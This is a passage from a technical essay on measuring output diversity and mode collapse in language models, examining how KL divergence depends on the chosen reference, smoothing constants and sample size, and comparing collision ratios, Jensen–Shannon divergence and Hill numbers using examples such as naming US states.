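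They made this comparison for runs of one to five words. With single words, the context plays no part, and the probability depends only on how common the word is. This is the kind of count in the US-state experiment. With five-word runs, the probability of the last word depends on the four before it:

Pr(word | four previous words) = count of all five words / count of the first four

When the five-word run never occurs in the corpus, the method drops the earliest word and tries again with the shorter run, multiplying the result by a fixed discount. This procedure is called Stupid Backoff. Applied to the states, it would give a corpus reference that reflects at least a few words of the request, instead of one that counts every mention alike.

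The most direct reference is the base model's own probability for each state name, which requires no counting. A researcher can give the model a quiz-style text that ends just before the answer to "Name a US state" and read off these probabilities. The probability of a name with several tokens is the product of its token probabilities, so if "New" has a probability of 0.20 and "York" follows it with a probability of 0.70, New York has 0.14. The fifty values then need rescaling to add up to 1, because the model will also give some probability to other continuations. A base model does not follow instructions reliably and its answers vary with the wording, so several quiz texts would be better than one. If the resulting distributions differed strongly, there would be no single base distribution to recover.

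The researcher would have three sets of shares for the fifty states: mentions in the corpus (M), the base model's answers (B), and the probabilities the aligned model states when prompted (V). The informative states are those where M and B differ. If M gives Washington 6% and B gives it 2%, a stated probability near 2% would suggest that the aligned model is recovering the base model's distribution, while one near 6% would suggest that it is reflecting word frequency. Over the whole list, the researcher would compare KL(B||V) with KL(M||V). If M and B were nearly identical, the corpus would be a good substitute for the base model, but the source of V would remain unclear.

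Closeness to B would not be conclusive, since a model could have learned which states people tend to name. The researcher could therefore also ask the aligned model how often web pages mention each state and what share of the population each state has. If all three tables were the same, the request for possible answers would have elicited only general knowledge of the states.

An experiment that changes the base model would give stronger evidence. A researcher could continue training one copy on quiz texts in which the answer to "Name a US state" is usually Nebraska, and a second copy on texts that mention Nebraska equally often but never as an answer, then give both the same alignment training. If stated probabilities follow word counts, they should be similar in the two aligned models, because Nebraska is equally frequent in both sets of texts. If verbalized sampling recovers the base model's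 answers, Nebraska's stated probability should be much higher in the first model. Before alignment, the researcher would have to check that the extra training had changed the base copies' answers as intended.

An invented language removes the uncertainty about the reference altogether. Skobelev and colleagues fitted models to two synthetic languages with distributions that they had set themselves, and repeated the fits to see how much the results varied. With the target p known exactly, they could explain why a model repeats itself too much. If b is the average error in the model's share for an answer, the expected sum of the squared shares is

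Σp² + 2Σpb + Σb² + variance

where the last term is the variation between fits, summed over the answers. Dividing by Σp² gives the expected collision ratio. The squared errors and the variance can only push it above 1. The term 2Σpb can push it either way, and is negative when the model underrates answers that are common in the target. For most of their models, the squared errors and the variance dominated, and the result was mode collapse.

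This breakdown depends on knowing p. When word counts stand in for the target, repeated fits cannot distinguish a mistake in the counts from an error b in the model. Using a synthetic language also has limits, since Skobelev and colleagues began some fits from a concentrated distribution resembling the target, which they concede is arguably not a realistic model of pretraining from scratch.

### Choosing a reference for a purpose

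Since the question about states has no correct distribution, a researcher has to decide what the answers are for. Arabi and colleagues note that the only target Zhang and colleagues specified in a prompt was a fair die. The prompt for the states did not tell the model to reproduce corpus frequencies, so a model that departs from them has not failed to follow an instruction. These are the main candidates for P:

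| Reference | What a small divergence would indicate | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The model gives every correct answer about equally often | Random selection, or test data that covers all cases |
| Base model's answers | Further training left the proportions of the answers nearly unchanged | Measuring the effect of alignment |
| Corpus mentions | The answers follow how often text names each state | Studying the influence of word frequency |
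| Population | The answers resemble where people live | Simulating addresses or survey respondents |
| Category norms | The answers resemble what people say when asked for an example | Simulating human replies |

Equal shares are a suitable reference for anyone who wants the less common answers to appear. Zhang and colleagues use this reference in another experiment and call it ideal for measuring whether a model reaches its rarely used knowledge. They told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give only answers with a probability below a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 1.0, which has no effect, to 0.01. On the 40-question benchmark, the divergence from equal shares generally fell as the threshold fell, although GPT-4.1's rose sharply at 0.01. Precision was highest at a threshold of 0.9 and declined gradually as the threshold fell further, so some of the extra variety was wrong answers.

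A model's answers cannot match both the corpus shares and equal shares, so a prompt that makes the model name every state equally often leaves its answers 0.438 nats from the corpus. A claim that a method "lowers the KL divergence" is therefore meaningful only if the reference is specified.

The base model's answers are the natural reference for claims about alignment, because mode collapse in this sense is a change from one version of a model to the next. Matching them does not guarantee quality, since a base model may itself heavily favour California, and an aligned model that reproduced this preference would have a KL divergence of zero while giving little variety. The practical reason for using a corpus instead is that outsiders cannot obtain the base model's answers for most commercial models.

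Population shares make sense when each answer represents a person. In a set of 1,000 invented customers for a national shop, about 120 should live in California and two in Wyoming, based on the 2020 census. Equal shares would put 20 in each state, ten times the right number for Wyoming. Neither the corpus nor the base model would be a good substitute for population shares, since how often "Washington" appears in the corpus depends partly on news from the capital. Anyone who needs population shares can put them in the prompt, or draw the states with a random-number generator and use the model only for the customers' other details.

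In studies of category norms, psychologists ask many people to list members of a category, such as fruits, and record how many people mention each one. Battig and Montague published a widely used collection of these norms in 1969, and Van Overschelde and colleagues published an updated one in 2004. Norms for US states would be the closest human equivalent of the experiment with language models, because people would be answering nearly the same question.

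Such norms can yield two references: the share of people who name a state first, which corresponds to direct prompting, and the share who list it at all, which corresponds to list prompting. The second is much more even because each person can name many states. Where the researchers recruited participants would also matter, because people may well think of their own state first. A model that matched the first answers of students in Maryland would name Maryland far too often to simulate the whole country.

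## How missing answers and small samples change the KL value

Even with a fixed reference, one set of replies can have very different KL values. Claude 4 Sonnet's 500 direct replies named only three states. Measured against equal shares for all 50 states, their KL value can be anywhere from 2.2 to 17.9, depending on what number a researcher replaces the 47 zeros with. The value also depends on the order of the two distributions and the number of replies. Even a sampler that follows the reference perfectly can get a poor score from a hundred draws.

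### The order of the two distributions

Suppose the model in the seasons example stops naming winter, and its hundred replies are now "summer" 70 times and "spring" and "autumn" 15 times each. KL(Q||P) weights each season by its share of the model's answers, so winter, with a share of zero, adds nothing. Measured against equal shares, KL(Q||P) rises only from 0.45 to 0.57 nats. KL(P||Q) weights each season by its share in the reference, where winter still has 0.25, so it becomes infinite.

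KL(P||Q) is large when a model leaves out answers that are common in the reference, while KL(Q||P) is large when a model often gives answers that are rare in the reference. Like KL(P||Q), KL(Q||P) can be infinite, which happens if the model replies "Toronto" even once and the reference gives Toronto no probability.

As long as every reply is in the reference, KL(Q||P) can be at most ln(1/P_min), where P_min is the smallest share in the reference. A model that always names the same state has a divergence of ln(1/P(a)), where P(a) is that state's reference share. For a state with a 2% share, this is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

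For direct prompting, Zhang and colleagues report KL values against the corpus of 14.886 for GPT-4.1 and 16.160 for Claude 4 Sonnet, which are far too high to be realistic values of KL(Q||P). For KL(Q||P) to reach 14.886, a model would have to concentrate on a state that accounts for about one in three million state mentions, or about one in 30,000 if the logarithms were base 2. However, "California" and "Texas" are among the most common state names in the corpus. The values must therefore come from KL(P||Q). Since KL(P||Q) is infinite when states are missing from the model's answers, the calculation must have replaced the zeros with positive values.

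### What a smoothing constant does

The usual substitute is a smoothing constant, ε, a tiny probability for each answer that never appeared. Let M be the missing mass, meaning the total reference share of those answers. The divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(P||Q) = Σ(named) P ln(P/Q) + Σ(missing) P ln P + M ln(1/ε)

Only the last part contains ε. A program may also rescale Q to add up to 1 again, but for a tiny ε this makes no visible difference. If the missing answers make up three quarters of the reference, M is 0.75, and each tenfold cut in ε adds 0.75 × ln 10, or about 1.7 nats. Changing ε from 10^-6 to 10^-10 would therefore raise the score by about 6.9 nats, even if the replies stayed the same.

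When ε is very small, the last part outweighs the other two, and the score largely measures missing mass. The score then closely follows coverage, as the 40-question benchmark shows. Under direct prompting, Claude 4 Sonnet covered 5% of the correct answers and had an average divergence of 15.85, while DeepSeek R1 covered 15% and had 12.08. Across all eight models, the correlation between average coverage and average divergence is −0.98, so the KL column adds little information beyond the coverage column for these replies.

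The sample is also too small to justify a tiny ε. If a state had a probability of 0.6%, 500 independent replies would still miss it about 5% of the time. Its absence is therefore weak evidence against a probability such as 0.5%, yet setting ε to 10^-10 gives the state a probability of one in ten billion.

### Working back from the published values

Zhang and colleagues describe the US-state experiment without giving the order of the distributions, the base of the logarithms or the value of ε. The documentation for their software package lists a script for the experiment but no formula, so the reconstruction below is an inference from the published numbers.

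Claude's published divergence from equal shares, 0.892, matches the earlier calculation of KL(Q||P) over only the three states it named. Over the same states, KL(P||Q) would be 2.00, and KL(Q||P) with base-2 logarithms would be 1.29. The calculation for this entry therefore seems to have used natural logarithms, put Q first, and left out the states Claude didn't name.

The corpus value of 16.160 needs the other order and all fifty states. The published list results imply that the corpus shares have an entropy of 3.47 nats, so

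16.16 ≈ −3.47 + (a few tenths for the three named states) + M ln(1/ε)

Each candidate for ε then implies a value of M, and so a combined corpus share for California, Texas and Ohio:

| ε | Combined share the three states would need |
|---|---|
| 10^-8 | Impossible, as M would exceed 1 |
| 10^-9 | About 6% |
| 10^-10 | About 16% |
| 10^-11 | About 24% |
| 10^-12 | About 31% |

Three average states would have 6%, which is too little for a group that includes the second and fourth most mentioned states. A share of 31% for California, Texas and Ohio is too much, because New York, Washington and Florida are respectively at least as common in the corpus, so the six together would hold at least 62%. Even if the other 44 states shared the rest equally, the entropy could not exceed about 3.2 nats, which is too low. A share of 24% is barely consistent with the entropy. Assuming natural logarithms and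 the same constant for every missing state, 10^-10 is the only one of these round values that fits comfortably.

No single formula produces both of Claude's published values. The calculation behind the corpus value, with an ε of 10^-10, would give 17.9 for equal shares instead of the published 0.892. The two values were probably calculated differently, which may be why the table makes Claude's direct replies look much closer to equal shares than to the corpus.

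Leaving out the missing states is worse than choosing either order, because it can give a good score to a model with mode collapse. If a model always answered "California", it would be compared with an equal distribution over that one state, and its divergence would be zero, the best possible score.

In the earlier version of the experiment, which used 50 answers per format, Claude's direct replies had a divergence of 0.759 from the corpus, compared with 16.160 in the later version. Claude's behaviour seems to have been almost the same in both. Under the same three-state calculation, counts of 47, 2 and 1 would give the earlier divergence from equal shares, 0.833. Those counts would put the leading state at 94%, compared with 95% in the later version. The corpus divergence rose more than twentyfold probably because the first calculation left out the states missing from the replies, while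 the second gave them a tiny probability.

The die-rolling results again appear to be KL(Q||P). Their averages, 0.926 for direct prompting and 1.163 with reasoning first, are below the maximum for that order, which is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. With the order reversed and an ε of 10^-10, a model that left out one face would score at least 3.4. The KL values for dice are therefore probably not comparable with those for states, even though both experiments are in the same paper.

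### What a perfect sampler would score

Suppose a sampler gives each of the fifty states a probability of exactly 1/50, and a researcher draws from it 100 times. On average, about 6.6 states will be missing by chance, matching the 87% coverage calculated earlier. With an ε of 10^-10, each missing state adds 0.02 × ln(0.02/10^-10), or 0.38 nats, to KL(P||Q). The contributions of the other states nearly cancel out, so the expected score is about 2.5 nats, although the sampler's true divergence is zero.

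A single run can also score well above or below this average, because the number of missing states has a standard deviation of about 2. A run that misses four states would score roughly 1.6, and one that misses nine would score roughly 3.4.

KL(P||Q) can rank a worse sampler above a perfect one. Suppose a model answers "California" 51 times and names every other state once. Half its answers are the same state, but KL(P||Q) is only 0.61 because no state is missing. A sampler that picks every state with equal probability would score far worse.

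The other order has a much lower floor. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains it intuitively: entropy measures variability, and entropy estimated from a limited sample tends to come out too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this and links the shortfall to a KL divergence. For any sample Q from a true distribution P,

−Σ Q ln P = H(Q) + KL(Q||P)

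Averaged over many samples, the left side equals H(P), because each answer's average share of the sample equals its probability under P. The expected value of KL(Q||P) is therefore the average amount by which the sample's entropy falls below H(P). For K possible answers and N draws, this is approximately (K − 1)/(2N).

For 50 states and 100 draws, the formula gives 49/200, or 0.245 nats, and an exact calculation gives 0.28. At 500 draws, both give about 0.05. The floor depends on the number of draws per answer, so 1,000 draws from 500 equally likely answers would also have a floor of about 0.28.

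These formulas assume independent draws, so they don't apply to answers from lists. Five lists of 20 give a hundred answers from five calls, and the model avoids repeats within each list. If every list were a random choice of 20 different states, about 3.9 states would be missing on average, and KL(P||Q) would be about 1.5 instead of 2.5. If the model wrote the same 20 states each time, 30 would be missing and KL(P||Q) would be 11.1. If it instead wrote two lists of all fifty states, also a hundred answers, KL(P||Q) would be zero.

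Stated probabilities have no counting error because they aren't estimated by counting replies. Their uncertainty comes from differences between tables. Rounding can still produce zeros, since a state with a probability of 0.004 becomes 0.00 at two decimal places.

### Larger samples and smoothed counts

The simplest remedy is to collect more replies. With about 340 independent draws, a perfect sampler of fifty equally likely states would miss only 0.05 states on average. An uneven reference needs more draws, since a state with a 0.2% share needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance of appearing. However, more replies do not solve the problem for a collapsed model. If its probability of answering "Vermont" is one in a billion, no sample of practical size is likely to include that answer.

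Additive smoothing replaces the arbitrary ε with a small amount added to every count. Adding 1 to each state's count changes Claude's 475, 24 and 1 to 476, 25 and 2, gives every other state a count of 1, and raises the total from 500 to 550. In Bayesian terms, the added counts form a Dirichlet prior and work like replies seen before the test began.

Good–Turing estimation estimates the total probability of the unseen answers as the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of replies. Only one state appeared exactly once in Claude's 500 replies, so the estimate is 1/500, or 0.2%, for all 47 missing states together. This is their estimated share of the model's answers, whereas M is their share of the reference. The method works well for a perfect sampler with 100 draws. About 13.5 states should appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 13.5%, close to the missing states'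 true average share of 13.3%.

The choice of method changes Claude's score against equal shares considerably:

| Treatment of the 47 missing states | Probability given to each | KL(P\|\|Q) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 10^-10 | 0.0000000001 | 17.9 |
| Add 0.01 to every count | 0.00002 | 6.4 |
| Good–Turing total, split equally | 0.00004 | 5.7 |
| Add 0.5 to every count | 0.00095 | 2.8 |
| Add 1 to every count | 0.0018 | 2.2 |

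Additive smoothing pulls the answers towards equal shares, most strongly in small samples. Ten replies that are all "California" give a divergence of only 0.13 after adding 1 to every count, about the same as the 0.12 that a perfect sampler would average in samples of 100 draws. Good–Turing estimation uses the answers that appear once to estimate the total probability of the missing answers. If Claude had never named Ohio, that estimate would be zero and the divergence would be infinite again. The method also gives only the total, so splitting it equally among the missing answers is a guess.

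For an open model, a researcher can avoid zeros by reading the probability of each state name directly, and the exact sum over fifty names is easy to compute. Two models can write far too many texts to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* warns that the simple estimate is right on average but varies a lot and can be negative. In the original seasons example, an answer of "summer" contributes ln(0.7/0.25), or 1.03, and any other season contributes −0.92. Two draws that both missed summer would give an estimate of −0.92, although the true KL(Q||P) is 0.45.

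### Correcting the bias

Statisticians have long tried to correct entropy estimates from small samples. According to *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), Miller proposed the first correction. The result, now known as the Miller–Madow estimator, adds the expected shortfall back:

corrected H = H(Q) + (K − 1)/(2N)

For 100 draws from the perfect sampler, the average entropy is 3.63 nats, below the true value of 3.91. The correction raises the average to 3.88 if K counts all fifty states. *Neural Joint Entropy Estimation* (2020) instead bases the correction on the number of answers that appear in the sample, which would give 3.84 here. For Claude's direct replies, the correction is 0.002 with three answers and 0.049 with fifty, so neither version would change the conclusion that the replies are highly concentrated.

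The same correction works for KL(Q||P) against any fixed reference P. This divergence equals −H(Q) − Σ Q ln P, and the sample estimate of the second term is already right on average, so subtracting (K − 1)/(2N) removes most of the bias. The correction doesn't fix KL(P||Q), which requires taking the logarithm of zero when an answer in P is missing from the sample.

*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that, for any distribution, the bias of the uncorrected entropy is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/N), where K is the number of possible answers and N is the number of draws. For fifty states, this limit is 0.40 nats at 100 draws and 0.09 at 500. Some of the paper's other guarantees require at least 15 draws per possible answer, or 750 for the states. The paper also cites a result by Paninski that if the number of draws grows only in proportion to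 the number of answers, the worst-case error never shrinks to zero, with or without the Miller–Madow correction. A benchmark that used two draws per answer would therefore not become more accurate with longer lists.

Paninski also proposed an alternative in 2003. It searches a class of linear estimators for one that minimises an upper bound on the error, according to *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013). The same paper describes a coverage-adjusted estimator, which combines the observed answers with an estimate of their total probability. "Coverage" here means that total probability, not the share of the answer list that a model has named.

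Corrections can fail badly when data are sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested four of them on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, which cannot be negative. In the sparsest data, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 3.7 bits and pushed one estimate down to −3.2 bits. A researcher can tell that a negative estimate is wrong, but errors from the coverage-based corrections are harder to notice. According to the paper, these corrections "fail silently", giving plausible but wrong numbers.

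### Intervals and simulated baselines

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might vary. To compute one, a program draws a new set of calls at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. It does this thousands of times. It has to resample whole calls because the 20 answers in a list are not independent. With only five calls, there are 126 different combinations, so the interval will be rough.

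A bootstrap resample cannot contain an answer that never appeared in the original sample, so every resample of Claude's direct replies lacks the same 47 states. About 37% of the resamples also lack Ohio. With an ε of 10^-10, the score against equal shares would mostly stay between about 17.9 and 18.3. This narrow interval would make the score look precise, although another choice of ε could move it by ten nats or more.

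Simulating a perfect sampler shows what score to expect from chance alone. The researcher draws as many answers from the reference as the model gave, scores them with the same formula and the same ε, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the model's score is no worse than most of the simulated ones, the test has not detected a departure from the reference. Arabi and colleagues' correction for sample size uses the same idea. For lists, the simulation has to match the format, for example by drawing 20 different states at a time. The researcher must also decide how a perfect list would reflect a reference in which some states are more common than others.

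### Measures with an upper limit

Some measures don't need ε. One is total variation distance, which Jang and colleagues used and which cannot exceed 1. It is always at least the missing mass M, so each omitted answer still counts, but only in proportion to its reference share.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, R = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P||R) + ½ KL(Q||R)

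R is above zero wherever P or Q is, so the result is always finite. Swapping P and Q does not change it, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Each answer the model never gives adds ln 2 times half of that answer's reference share.

The table compares these measures for the perfect sampler and for Claude's direct replies, with equal shares as the reference throughout:

| Measure | Perfect sampler, 100 draws | Perfect sampler, 500 draws | Claude 4 Sonnet, 500 replies |
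|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P\|\|Q), ε = 10^-10 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 17.9 |
| KL(Q\|\|P) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 3.71 |
| Total variation | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Claude's replies are far from the perfect sampler's on every measure, so the evidence of concentration doesn't depend on the choice of formula. With a finite sample, even a perfect sampler usually scores above zero on the bounded measures, and a total variation of 0.27 from a hundred draws could be due to chance.

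Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence also compress the differences between narrow models. A model that used only five states, each equally often, would score 0.90 on the first and 0.53 on the second, not far below Claude's 0.96 and 0.62. Its effective number of answers, calculated from entropy, would be 5, compared with 1.23 for Claude.

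## Why closeness to a reference is not the same as diversity

Even an exact KL value doesn't show whether a model's answers are more concentrated or more varied than the reference. It measures only the size of the mismatch, so a model can score worse because its answers are more varied.

### Opposite errors with the same score

Suppose the reference gives answer A a share of 0.7 and answer B a share of 0.3. One model answers A 90% of the time, and another answers A 42.5% of the time. Their values of KL(P||Q) are almost identical:

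0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154

0.7 ln(0.7/0.425) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.575) ≈ 0.349 − 0.195 = 0.154

Yet the first model repeats itself more than the reference does, and the second repeats itself less. The table adds two further models for comparison:

| Shares of A and B | KL(P\|\|Q) | Collision probability | Effective number, from collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (the reference) | 0 | 0.58 | 1.72 |
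| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 0.425 and 0.575 | 0.154 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.339 | 0.58 | 1.72 |

The equal split is the most varied distribution possible over two answers, but its divergence from the reference is above zero. The last model is exactly as varied as the reference but has the largest divergence, because it swaps the probabilities of the two answers.

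Rewriting the formula shows why this happens:

KL(P||Q) = −Σ P(a) ln Q(a) − H(P)

KL(P||Q) includes the entropy of the reference, H(P), but not the entropy of the model's answers, H(Q). Reversing the order gives KL(Q||P) = −H(Q) − Σ Q(a) ln P(a). More varied answers lower the first term, but they usually include more answers that are rare in the reference, which raises the second.

Being closer to the reference does mean being more diverse if the reference P gives each of K answers an equal share. The cross-entropy term is then always ln K, so KL(Q||P) = ln K − H(Q), and any fall in the divergence is a rise in entropy of the same size. With an uneven reference, such as corpus counts, a fall in the divergence may not mean more diversity.

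### Fifty equal shares against the corpus

In the US-state experiment, the plain lists were as diverse as possible, but Claude 4 Sonnet's less diverse stated probabilities were closer to the corpus's uneven distribution of states (a KL divergence of 0.122 nats, compared with 0.438 for the lists).

Zhang and colleagues compare the outputs by their fidelity to the corpus, writing that the lists fail to recover the peaks in its distribution, while verbalized sampling preserves them "without over-uniformity". This fairly describes which output is closer to the corpus. But the paper also makes the broader claim that verbalized sampling restores diversity, and on these figures a plain list is more diverse. Verbalized sampling is both closer to the corpus and more diverse only when compared with direct prompting.

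In a milder case from the 40-question benchmark, o3's answers diverged much less from the corpus when it used verbalized sampling with reasoning first than when it gave a plain list (2.73 against 3.68), but they covered no more of the correct answers (69% against 70%).

Effective numbers would show whether each distribution is more or less diverse than the corpus. Calculated from entropy, the effective number of states is about 1.2 for Claude's direct replies, 33 for its stated probabilities and 50 for the lists, compared with 32 for the corpus. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for longer text. It prompts open models with the beginnings of texts from their training data, then compares the effective number of continuations in the models' outputs with the number in the data.

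Effective numbers have the opposite weakness because they don't depend on which answers are common, as with the seasons. In the 2020 census, California had about 12% of the population of the fifty states and Wyoming about 0.17%. If a model named states in proportion to population but swapped these two, its entropy, collision probability and coverage would all match those of the population shares. Its KL divergence from those shares would be about 0.50, slightly higher than the 0.45 of a model that named every state equally often.

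### How much a small divergence guarantees

A model that matches the reference exactly must also have the same variety, so a small enough divergence should guarantee roughly the right variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this precise:

|C(Q) − C(P)| ≤ √KL(P||Q)

In words, the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The proof has three steps:

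1. Draw two independent answers. "The two answers match" is an event, and its probability under P and under Q cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs.
2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2).
3. The KL divergence between the distributions of pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, so the limit becomes √(2KL/2), or √KL.

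The theorem works well for describing the limit as the KL divergence approaches zero. Supervised fine-tuning lowers a model's cross-entropy on example answers, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant, H(P). If training brought the divergence close to zero, the model would have to repeat itself about as often as the people or texts it learned from.

The guarantee is weak at realistic values. Suppose the reference has 30 effective answers, measured by collisions, so its collision probability is 0.033. With a divergence of 0.122, the figure for Claude's stated probabilities, the model's collision probability could be higher by as much as √0.122, or 0.35. That would bring it to 0.38, or only about 2.6 effective answers. Guaranteeing even 20 effective answers would require a divergence below 0.0003.

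The bound guarantees nothing when the divergence is 1 or more, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The lowest average divergence in the 40-question benchmark is 3.22. Divergence adds up from token to token, so long replies easily reach 1 nat. An average of 0.01 nats per token is enough over 100 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for their experiment on computer programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

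The actual variety is usually well above this minimum. For example, if the reference has 30 equally common answers, a model could name one of them 20% of the time and each of the other 29 equally often. Its divergence would be 0.123, and its effective number by collisions would be about 16.

Skobelev and colleagues also give a bound that is often sharper. It uses the ordinary geometric distance between the two lists of shares, d = √Σ(Q − P)²:

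|C(Q)/C(P) − 1| ≤ 2d√N + Nd²

where N is the reference's effective number by collisions. In the example with 30 answers, d is about 0.17, and the bound guarantees at least 8 effective answers, compared with 2.6 from the theorem and 16 in fact. They checked this bound on 150,000 contexts from 100 small models trained on a synthetic language. It always held, but the median error was only 14% of what the bound allowed.

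Neither bound is much use once the model's answer distribution is known, because the collision probability is then easy to calculate directly. The bounds also don't show whether the error is positive or negative, since they limit only its absolute size.

### The collision ratio on surveys and code

The collision ratio, R = C(Q)/C(P), does show the direction. It is above 1 for mode collapse and below 1 for over-dispersion. In the two-answer example, the two models that were each 0.154 nats from the reference have ratios of 1.41 and 0.88.

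For the US states, Claude's direct replies have a ratio of about 45 against equal shares (0.90/0.02). The plain lists have a ratio of 1 against equal shares but at most 0.65 against the corpus, so they are too varied when measured against the corpus. The 0.65 limit comes from the corpus's entropy. An effective number calculated from collisions is never larger than one calculated from entropy, so the corpus's collision probability must be at least 1/32.

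In their survey experiment, Skobelev and colleagues divided respondents into demographic groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and calculated how often two different people in a group gave the same answer. They then described a member of the group in the prompt, asked the model to choose an answer, and read its probability for each option. They included only combinations of question and group with at least 60 respondents. The table gives the median ratio before fine-tuning on survey answers and after fine-tuning on all the available training data:

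| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |

Gemma 3 4B started with a ratio of 2.92 on the World Values Survey, meaning it had about a third as many effective answers as people did. After roughly 3,000 training examples, all twelve medians stayed within 10% of 1. The human figures include people whose answers were in the training data, but the final medians were still between 1.01 and 1.05 when compared only with people whose answers were not.

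A model can have about the right variety and still put too much probability on the wrong options. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's median ratios were between 0.99 and 1.10, close to the human level of variety. Yet the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey, so for a typical question, nearly a third or more of the model's probability was on the wrong options. This is the same problem as swapping California and Wyoming, but in real data. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced the median distance to between 0.06 and 0.11.

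A little fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey worse, raising it to 2.22 before it returned to 0.99. A median near 1 can hide errors on individual questions, because a model could be too repetitive on half of them and too varied on the other half.

KL divergence and error in variety were also only loosely related in the survey results. Skobelev and colleagues ranked the combinations of question and group after full fine-tuning, once by KL divergence and once by the absolute gap in collision probability. The rank correlation was only 0.26 to 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The combinations with the worst fit by KL divergence were often not the ones with the largest error in variety.

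For programming problems, exact repeats are too rare to count, so they measured how similar two programs' structures were. They converted each program into a tree, ignoring comments and variable names, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The similarity is 1 minus the number of changes divided by the total number of nodes in both trees. If two trees have 34 nodes each and differ by 2 changes, their similarity is 1 − 2/68, or about 0.97. The theorem still holds when a similarity between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

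They compared the average similarity of a model's programs with that of accepted human solutions to the same problem. On problems with enough usable output before and after full fine-tuning, the median ratio fell from 1.64 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 4B and from 1.04 to 0.97 for Gemma 2 2B. It rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for the 2B Qwen model and from 0.84 to 1.00 for the 4B Qwen model.

The low initial ratios of the Qwen models are less certain than the survey results. Skobelev and colleagues could compare only valid Python outputs, which at first made up 43% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs and 14% of the larger one's. The models also ran with different default settings. A ratio of 0.74 means that the model's programs resembled one another less than people's solutions did, but this isn't an achievement in itself, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the programs worked.

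### Entropy, coverage and the Hill numbers

R depends only on collision probability, which gives little weight to rare answers. Suppose a model names 22 states equally often and never names the other 28. Its collision probability is 1/22. The census shares have a collision probability of about 1/22.3, because a few large states hold much of the population. With population as the reference, the ratio is therefore about 1.02, which suggests almost perfect variety even though 28 states are missing.

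Ecologists faced a similar problem with counts of species. According to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025), they defined dozens of diversity measures, until one critic complained that species diversity had become a "nonconcept". A growing number of them have since settled on the Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973:

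D_q = (Σ Q(a)^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q controls how much rare answers count. At q = 0, every answer that appears counts equally, so D₀ is the number of different answers. For a sample of correct answers, dividing D₀ by the length of the list gives coverage. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is e^H, the effective number from entropy. At q = 2, it gives 1/C, the effective number from collisions. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common answer.

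| Answers | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 51 times, every other state once | 50 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Ten states, ten times each | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All states in proportion to population | 50 | 32 | 22 | 8.4 |
| Twenty-two states equally often | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The first model is more diverse than the second by coverage and entropy, but less diverse by collision probability. Each ranking is right for some purpose. If two people each ask once, the first model gives them the same state about 27% of the time, and the second 10%. Someone who collects hundreds of replies and removes the duplicates would get more states from the first. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) recommends looking at Hill numbers of every order, which would reveal such a reversal.

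Researchers who want a single figure often choose order 1. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the variety of factual claims in models' answers, uses order 1 because a simple count ignores how often each claim appears and entropy's logarithmic scale makes comparisons hard to interpret.

Like coverage, the other Hill numbers don't show whether the answers are correct. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates validity, which corresponds to precision, from diversity, which is e^H calculated over the correct answers and divided by the number of correct answers that exist. By this definition, the US-state answers have a diversity of about 0.02 for Claude's direct replies, 0.66 for its stated probabilities and 1 for a complete list.

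This definition assumes that all correct answers are equally desirable. If all the replies are correct, the score equals e^(−KL(Q||P)), where P gives every correct answer an equal share. With any other P, the same formula would no longer measure diversity.

The Hill numbers also treat any two different answers as completely different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among their shortcomings and proposes measures that account for similarity. A model that names only the six New England states and one that names only six states scattered across the country both have an effective number of 6, if each names its states equally often. This would matter for a survey of regional opinion, though it may not for a test of address forms.

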